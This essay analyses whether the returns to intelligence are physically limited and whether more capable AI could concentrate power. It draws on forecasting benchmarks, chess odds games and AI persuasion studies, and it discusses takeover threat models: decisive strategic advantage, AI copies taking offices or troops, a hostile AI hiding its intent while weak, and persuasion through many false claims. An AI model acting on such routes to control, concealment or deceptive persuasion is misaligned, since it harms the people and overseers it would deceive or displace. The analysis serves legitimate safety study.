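# Physical limits on the returns to intelligence, and whether more capable AI could concentrate power

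## What is being claimed, and how to keep intelligence and power apart

The returns to intelligence are the extra progress towards a goal that comes from applying more intelligence to it while everything else stays fixed. If a better chemist finds more drugs in the same laboratory, the additional drugs are the return. This matters for AI because many researchers expect AI systems to become far more intelligent than any person, but disagree about how much power this would bring. Power here means the ability to decide what happens to people and physical resources, even when others resist. Some expect such a system, or the company or government that owns it, to gain control over much of the world. Others expect limits of matter, time, data and human cooperation to constrain it, and rivals to share in whatever it gains.

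In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treated the returns to intelligence as an economic question. An air force needs both planes and pilots, he wrote, and more pilots do not help once the planes run out. Similarly, one can ask what else a task needs besides intelligence, and when those other things become the limit. He rejected both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied that human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints will slow progress more than Amodei supposes. This disagreement is about the speed of progress and leaves open who would be in charge at the end.

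### Four claims that travel together

The sceptical case often runs as a single argument, but it contains four claims:

1. Returns to intelligence diminish.
2. Physical inputs put a cap on them.
3. A decentralised world spreads the gains.
4. Nobody can therefore turn a lead in AI into control.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose every doubling of intelligence added ten years to a healthy life. Each extra unit of intelligence would add less than the one before, but the total would have no ceiling, so diminishing returns do not imply a cap. If electricity caps what AI can produce, the cap strengthens whoever owns the power stations, because they own the bottleneck (the input whose shortage limits everything else). Widely shared gains do not rule out control by a few people either. Ordinary competition could bring cheap medicines and software to everybody while a few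 officers used AI to take over one army and, through it, one government.

In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, the political blogger Curtis Yarvin argues that there is no AI risk "because intelligence experiences a curve of diminishing returns". He may be right about the curve, but a small advantage can still decide a contest, and a group does not need infinite intelligence to seize a ministry. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), by contrast, lists as separate "heresies" the claims that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

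Anyone who predicts diminishing returns to machine intelligence has to say whether they expect machines to get better at the tasks they already do or to take over more tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks that need each other, some of which machines perform. When machines get slightly better at their existing tasks, the immediate rise in the rate of progress depends on the share of the research budget that goes to machines. With a share of 30%, machines that are 10% better speed up progress by about 3%. The share falls as the machines improve, because the tasks that still need people hold up the rest and absorb more of the money, so returns to further improvement can shrink. When machines take over more tasks, their share of the budget rises and returns can grow.

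### Two meanings of intelligence

Whether intelligence brings power depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) discusses a statement by 52 experts that defines it through mental skills such as reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without naming any skills. On this definition, intelligence is the effect of whatever capacities produce that success, possibly including some that humans lack. They wanted a measure that would work for dogs, flies and machines as well as for people.

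Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably end humanity, also favour a meaning of intelligence based on success. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online companion to their book, they complain that films portray clever characters as having memorised science facts and being bad at romance. They say English has no ordinary word for general mental competence that avoids this stereotype. They have a point, since judging people and choosing a strategy that works are mental skills too.

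Defining intelligence as success at achieving goals can build in the link to power. Most goals require people and resources, so someone who controls them will achieve more goals and count as more intelligent, however they gained that control. The claim that more intelligent systems will have more power then becomes true by definition. No evidence could count against it, and it gives no reason to think that better reasoning would gain an AI system control of an army.

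Legg and Hutter noticed a similar problem with animals. If success were measured by number of offspring, they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Their definition partly avoids the problem by considering success across a "wide range of environments". A ruler has succeeded in one environment, from one starting position. To find out how much of that success came from intelligence, one would have to put the same person in many other situations, without the office, and count how often they succeeded. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) sets Legg and Hutter's definition beside one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who describes a capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang's definition separates resources from intelligence, which suits the present purpose. It makes sense to count money, machines, office and legal authority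 separately from skill at reasoning (including reasoning about people), and then to ask how much of them that skill can win.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction between capability and power. They point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. This shows that brains alone were not enough, but not that they were dispensable, since no other species built the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, and want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that this is possible, so they focus on ensuring that a powerful system would not act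 against human interests.

An argument can also go wrong by changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway. James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), finds three meanings in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that shaped much of this debate. They are the ability to do nearly every mental task that humans do, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Runaway self-improvement is easiest to picture if intelligence is a single quantity that feeds its own growth, but the prediction that the system would also excel at hacking, persuasion and scientific research relies on the first meaning. Fodor thinks no one meaning supports both steps. A commenter replied that an AI system could improve several abilities at once, which seems right, so the argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. Fodor's point still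 matters because evidence that AI is improving at one ability, such as programming, is not yet evidence that it is improving at another, such as persuasion.

### Patel's argument and the replies

In his essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (16 May 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same reasoning, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

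Intelligence in the narrower sense, skill with abstract concepts, has almost no link to power. The most powerful people do not have the most of it, and physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with this kind of intelligence, though he offers no figures. AI developers mostly train their systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at them is not strongly connected with power. He grants that a digital mind could also have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

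In his view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president, for example, is powerful because the government gives the president authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. Games like Go and Diplomacy give the wrong idea of power because they are designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how the nation fares. He thinks this is because much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Smarter societies, he says, cooperate more, save more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Britain built an empire with the help of inventors such as Richard Trevithick, who died poor. (The national correlation is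 weaker evidence than it looks, because rich countries can also afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores.) Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, which he finds a better picture than one AI outthinking everyone.

Many of Patel's readers objected to drawing conclusions about machines from people. People are fairly close in intelligence, so we may learn little from the careers of human leaders about the effects of a much larger gap. One reader suggested comparing humans with lions instead. Another observed that intelligence can matter a great deal for reaching power even if it isn't what distinguishes the winners from their rivals, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

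On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Patel argued that humans have to spread the necessary abilities across different people. A brilliant physicist may be an idiot about politics, and a politician may have no idea what technology would let them do with their authority. A single AI system could in principle understand both, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Another reader, replying on Patel's own site, argued that one human on the savannah is not very powerful and a large group is, but one AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share what it has learned.

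These replies seriously weaken the argument from human careers, but they do less to weaken Patel's point about authority. A thousand copies of an unknown adviser can do the work of a thousand staff, but they have no office, land or troops until somebody hands these over or the copies find a way to take them. It is unclear how easily they could win trust. One reader pointed out that an AI system could talk to every voter individually, and another answered that this kind of reach grows faster than accountability for it.

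Patel's own forecast also allows for concentrated power, because the owners of a firm that outcompetes everyone could hold a great deal of it. As one reader remarked, Amazon wins partly because, as an organisation, it thinks very hard about its supply chain, so outcompeting and outthinking are not so different. If automated firms are the likely winners, the concentration of power depends a good deal on how many of them there are and whether governments can still tax and police them.

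### What "more intelligent AI" may mean

More intelligent AI may mean better answers, faster work, more copies, or better coordination among the copies. Bostrom drew a similar distinction, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Amodei's "powerful AI" has all of these advantages. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs as millions of copies that can collaborate.

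In the search for a drug, the advantages of more capable AI help in different ways. Better answers improve the first guess at the molecule, so researchers need fewer experiments. Faster work shortens the thinking between experiments but doesn't make the cells in the dish grow faster. More copies let researchers pursue many molecules at once, but they help little where each experiment has to build on the last. Better coordination keeps the copies from duplicating each other's work but may not remove their shared blind spots, so a million copies of one model could be worth much less than a million independent experts.

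The distinction also limits what an argument about diminishing returns can show. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Asia Times, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where any improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. His comparison is about the quality of answers, and he expects machines to have other advantages, including greater processing speed.

As of December 2026, AI matches parts of Amodei's description. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and does a growing share of their research. It is less dependable on open-ended professional work.

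### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to replace people as its main driver, then build stronger successors, which build still stronger ones.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other things that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The lead required depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder than destruction. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds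 that being much more powerful than an opponent does not guarantee control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. He also says an AI system might be able to overthrow or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to deliver a reliable victory to the country that built it.

The speed at which AI capabilities rise can affect how much power they bring. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even if it became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. But if the relative value of different resources changed suddenly and drastically, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Christiano thought this unlikely, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if capabilities rose slowly. Another commenter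 objected that nobody needs most of the world's output to dominate the world, since controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armies, may be enough. If so, a slow takeoff would not guarantee safety.

The links between better reasoning and control can then be checked one at a time:

1. How much room does a task leave for better judgement?
2. In a contest, can skill make up for fewer resources?
3. What does production need besides intelligence?
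4. Can AI research accelerate without more chips?
5. How fast could machines, energy supply and factories grow?
6. Does a decentralised world spread the gains?
7. Would a lead compound?
8. Could a small group take control without outproducing anyone?

We can test the answers against history by looking first at what expertise has done for individuals and small groups, then at what technical leads have done for the human species and for states.

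## How much room a task leaves for better judgement

A better reasoner can remove only the mistakes that come from reasoning badly. The error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available is called the irreducible error. It varies a great deal from task to task, so the gain from more intelligence depends on how much of a task's present error is irreducible.

### Why a perfect reasoner still errs

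Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability of an event, such as a government falling before the end of the year. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

Given everything anyone could know today, let the probability be 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7. Seven times in ten the event happens and the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. Three times in ten it doesn't, and the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49. The average is

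0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

When an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 0.7 averages 0.21. One who says 0.6 averages 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 0.5 averages 0.25. Perfect judgement therefore improves on ignorance by 0.04, and a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points gets three-quarters of that improvement.

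More generally, if the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Better reasoning can shrink only the second term. Because that term is the square of the mistake, the returns diminish. Cutting a mistake from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the term by 0.03, and removing the last 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01.

Only new information can reduce the first term. A minister who has read the coalition's private messages might correctly put the probability at 0.95, and so expect a score of about 0.05. An AI system that worked out where to look, or got hold of the messages, would also lower the limit on its expected score.

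A small gain in accuracy can also be worth a lot. Suppose a betting market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens. Someone who knows the true probability is 0.7 makes an average of ten cents per contract, a 17% return, although their expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In some systems even much better information helps remarkably little. A system is chaotic if small differences in its present state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. The time for which a forecast stays useful is roughly

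T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Here T is the prediction horizon, δ is the error in measuring the present state, Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/0.69, or about ten days, to the horizon. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days, so even a superintelligence that designed much better thermometers might still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

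The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes Clifford Sosin on this limit in a July 2026 essay, which Asia Times republished. Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts", for which it needs contact with reality.

The formula applies to forecasts of exact states. Averages can be much easier to predict, which is why we know that July in Prague will be warmer than January. Steering a system can also be easier than predicting its exact state. You can balance a broom on your palm without knowing which way it will tip in ten seconds, because you correct each wobble as it comes. A reader of Smith's blog Noahpinion pointed out that engineers control many machines this way, using simple rules that respond quickly to deviations.

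People with power can also control events instead of predicting them. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites the writer Carissa Véliz's view that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Unpredictability therefore hampers an adviser who has to commit to a plan a year ahead more than it hampers a ruler who can keep intervening. This advantage depends on already having power, so it doesn't help an AI system that is still trying to gain it.

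### Are people already near the limit?

In March 2026 François Chollet conjectured that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". An engine's efficiency is also a conversion ratio. Engineers can raise it towards a theoretical limit, but after that, getting more work from the engine takes more fuel. Chollet thinks the smartest people are close to the bound on intelligence but not quite at it. He also believes that people can get most of machines' other advantages, such as perfect recall, from external tools.

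Even if he is right about the ratio, total output has no ceiling as long as the inputs can grow. A bound may also be far above human performance. To show that more intelligence would add little, one has to show that people are close to the bound, probably task by task.

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI can far surpass people at chess, but that few real-world tasks expose human limitations so badly. They think many tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. They made the testable prediction that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuasion.

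The history of forecasting gives some reason to be cautious when estimating how well a task can be done. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts and found that they did barely better than random guesses. He later found a group of people, whom he called superforecasters, with real skill at such questions, so politics was considerably more predictable than one would have concluded from the experts' results.

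### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and the institute projected that AI would match them in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning that luck could explain the remaining gap.

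Harford reports that by October the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on the institute's index and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. Someone who calls everything 50-50 gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always right gets 100. These values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier). Under that formula, the perfect forecaster from the earlier example would score about 54 if every question concerned an event with a probability of 0.7. We therefore can't tell from a score of 68.9 how much room is left for improvement, because that depends on how predictable the questions are.

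The human baseline is also weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answer newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but I think the complaint is fair, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

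A further difficulty is that forecasters can copy market prices. On some questions, ForecastBench gives them a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system, the top-ranked AI at the time, came closest. The market price may already be near the limit of accuracy for such questions, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor, or too few questions may have resolved to show a small advantage.

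The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Each season, a team of its professional forecasters competes with a team of the best AI bots on the same new questions. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

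| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding weaker bots made the bot team much worse.

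The bots seem to have caught up mostly by doing more research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains why he no longer thinks AI is far behind. He still considers AI's judgement generally worse than people's, because it lacks the tacit knowledge they acquire by living. But he now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed, since people often use it only because the full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour, and for one question Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If this is how AI caught up, it fits Chollet's picture quite well, because the AI matches people by taking in more information, even if it extracts no more from each piece than a person would.

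Results on economic questions are mixed. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the AI system beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. National accounts, like earnings, come out every quarter and provide plenty of data, but a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank only matched the bank's economists in forecasting GDP, with an average error of 0.22 percentage points against their 0.21 (EconoTimes, *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts*, 2026). Good Judgment reports that in a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market, but relied heavily on market prices.

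As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds as they worded it: AI has matched trained forecasters but has not meaningfully outperformed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, lists the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but "now-falsified" is premature for forecasting. Their explanation, that people are already near the limit, is in more doubt than the prediction. If it is right, the bots should stay near zero in the Metaculus contest; otherwise they should pass people soon. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one point the following season. One season is too little to show whether they have reached a limit or their progress has only paused.

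Questions about what would happen *if* somebody did something are harder for AI, and they matter more to anyone planning to gain power. The Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reviewed the field. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Answers about cause and effect are also hard to score, because history runs only once. The institute is therefore testing AI on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

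### The mathematics results

Mathematics has almost none of the irreducible error that limits forecasts, because whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on unmeasured facts. Except where the axioms leave a question open, a mathematician starts with all the necessary information and needs only better or longer thinking.

Returns to machine intelligence in mathematics have been very large. In mid-2025, AI systems were winning gold medals in a competition for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months,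 more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These shares don't support the idea that machines are mainly good at hunting for counterexamples, which takes more patience than insight. Counterexamples also made up 21% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed in *On mass-produced math*. They estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

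These results count against any general claim that people are close to the limit. Thousands of gifted mathematicians had worked for decades on problems that a machine could solve in an afternoon. Chollet could answer that the machine succeeded through speed and memory and has no better conversion ratio than people. Even if so, capable AI would have that speed and memory too, so the distinction matters little for predicting what it would achieve.

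OpenAI's model also failed on about nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Being able to check an answer doesn't make it easy to find. One Noahpinion reader noted that for many planning and scheduling problems, the computation needed to find a perfect solution grows exponentially with the problem's size. Another replied that software routinely solves very large examples of one such problem, so how much this limit matters depends largely on which cases come up in practice.

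Solving a problem also doesn't guarantee that the result is useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. He expects some to have practical value eventually, once mathematicians or AI models have understood and applied the new ideas.

### Patterns too diffuse for people

Smith accepts in his July essay that human intelligence may already be near a limit at some tasks. He writes that Terence Tao is superhuman at mathematics but would probably sound like a fairly smart normal person if you asked him where to have lunch, and that AI may never answer that question much better. But he thinks this leaves out a kind of knowledge that people have hardly been able to use.

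Linguists and computer scientists spent decades looking for simple laws behind human communication and made little progress. Then large language models learned to write like people, although nobody can reduce what they learned to textbook rules. Smith calls such regularities "cloud laws". Technology can exploit them, but they are too complex for one person to grasp or explain to another. He suggests that economies, societies, plasmas and turbulent air may have them too.

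If he is right, the irreducible error in some fields is lower than it looks, because some of what people take for noise is a pattern. This would also undermine Chollet's view that groups of people with good tools can approach what AI does in science. A single AI system can hold a pattern with thousands of weak parts all at once, but people have to put what they know into words to share it, and such a pattern can't be put into words intact.

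The reader who raised the control of machines thought that engineers already manage without laws in many cases, and that AI has so far added only marginal benefits, for example in fusion reactors. Smith replied by asking why simple feedback rules had never produced natural language. That is a good answer, but language is an unusually favourable case, because there is a vast amount of text to learn from and any reader can judge the result at once. A government that wants to know how its population would react to a coup has only a few loosely similar cases, most of them from other countries and decades. There may well be a cloud law of coups, but it is hard to see how a person or a machine could learn it from so few examples.

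### Which tasks reward intelligence

The tasks on which AI has gone far beyond people have several features in common, including answers that can be checked. The research group Epoch AI chose the unsolved problems in its *FrontierMath* so that a computer program can test any proposed solution. A system can then generate many ideas, most of them bad, keep the good ones, and train on its successes. A political forecast cannot be checked until the outcome is known, and even then a single outcome hardly shows whether 60% or 70% was the better forecast.

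Better judgement also has more room to help when trials are quick and easy to run. A failed proof uses some computing time, but a failed drug trial takes years and may harm patients. Where trials are slow or need scarce equipment, the trials limit progress more than the quality of thinking does.

Stable rules matter because a system learns from the past. The rules of arithmetic don't change. Elections are less predictable because parties and voters react to what happened last time, and the development of AI has been even harder to predict. Alexander notes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize.

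People on both sides of the debate mistakenly generalise from one kind of task to all the others. An AI system that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to predict a war. Nor is a tie between bots and professional forecasters evidence that AI will stop at the human level in chemistry or programming.

This matters to the argument about power because plans to gain it usually involve different kinds of task. Breaking into a computer network has most of the features that reward intelligence. The attack either works or fails, the attacker can often practise on a copy, and the software stays the same until somebody updates it. Winning the loyalty of an officer corps has hardly any of these features. The plotters may not learn who is loyal until they act, a failed attempt could put them in prison, and the officers can change their minds. The mathematics results are therefore fairly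 good evidence about breaking into networks but poor evidence about winning officers' loyalty.

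## Whether skill can make up for fewer resources in a contest

Anyone who wants power has to beat opponents who may have far more money, machines and people. How much this matters depends on how large a material handicap superior skill can overcome. Chess players have long measured this by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting the game without some of their pieces.

### Chess with missing pieces

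For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played handicap games against Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any person. The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles saw no point in working out the details of such a fight, since the amateur should expect to lose.

Chess ratings convert the gap between two players into an expected score. A player who is D points behind can expect to score

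1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. titotal estimated their own rating at 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549. The gap is 2,449 points, so in an even game titotal could expect to score about one in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it played without its two bishops, each side won two games. Without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal took about 30 more games to get a win. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

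The method that worked was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once the players have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. Equal trades therefore favour the side with more material, and they also leave a clever opponent fewer pieces with which to set traps. The extra rook was less useful because a rook spends the opening stuck in a corner. By the time it could join the game, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference in material.

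titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They did not claim to know how large it would be in a conflict with a real AI system, and noted that human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered.

### Programs trained to play at a disadvantage

Stockfish was a poor choice for this test because it picks the moves that work best against an opponent who always finds the best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every line of play loses against such an opponent, so its search does little to favor positions in which a person would go wrong.

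The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions of it specially for odds games, and the results were very different. The table draws on the project's own accounts, Leela Chess Zero (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). It also draws on *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers.

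| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 strong players, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
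| A queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was the only person to win the prize for beating Leela when it started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. According to Leela Chess Zero, people need nearly the strength of an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela has no queen and they have all their pieces. An amateur like titotal would very probably lose most such games.

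The human players do much better when they have more time to think. At knight odds, Leela won six and drew four of ten blitz games against grandmaster Liang. The total match score in Leela Chess Zero (2025) implies that it drew three and lost one of the other four games. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin narrowly won a slow match against Leela at knight odds (Kaufman 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Kaufman estimates from the rook-odds games that a person plays about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three. By the formula above, a player who is 600 points stronger scores about 97%.

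In slow games, Kaufman now expects a typical International Master, rated about 2,400, to break even with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster, rated about 2,600, to break even at knight odds. So titotal's conclusion still holds, but skill can overcome a much larger handicap than the experiment suggested. The players who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem did so much as titotal had beaten Stockfish, by simplifying into endgames they knew how to win. But they had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%.

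The same caution applies to tests of AI systems in other contests. A system not trained to play from a weak position may do badly from one, and a later version trained to do so may do far better with no increase in general ability.

### Why chess may mislead

Chess probably understates what skill can do in some respects. A chess player cannot win over the opponent's pieces, borrow extra ones or invent new ones. The players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its opponent, whereas outside the game it could act many times before anyone responded. Both sides also see the whole board and know that they are playing. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI system would not reveal itself while it was weak, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

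In other respects, chess overstates how much skill can make up for fewer resources. The rules never change and both players can see the whole board, so chess has hardly any of the irreducible error that limits forecasts. Leela can also learn from vast numbers of practice games, while somebody planning to take over a country may get only one attempt, in which bad luck can ruin a good plan.

Human chess players also have to compete alone. The organisers of the Leela challenges refused the prize to anyone they suspected of using a chess program, since a person with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would win easily. Governments could accept such help. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI system that cooperates with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. This seems plausible as long as the people have far more resources than their opponent and can trust the AI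 system helping them.

### Persuasion

Many political contests are about what other people believe or do, so skill at persuasion could help someone gain resources. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

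The conditions in the experiments moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, many of which were false. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

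More computing power does not guarantee a more persuasive model. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. A small, freely available model also matched the weaker GPT-4o version when it wrote several replies and sent the one that a second model rated most persuasive.

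*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity.

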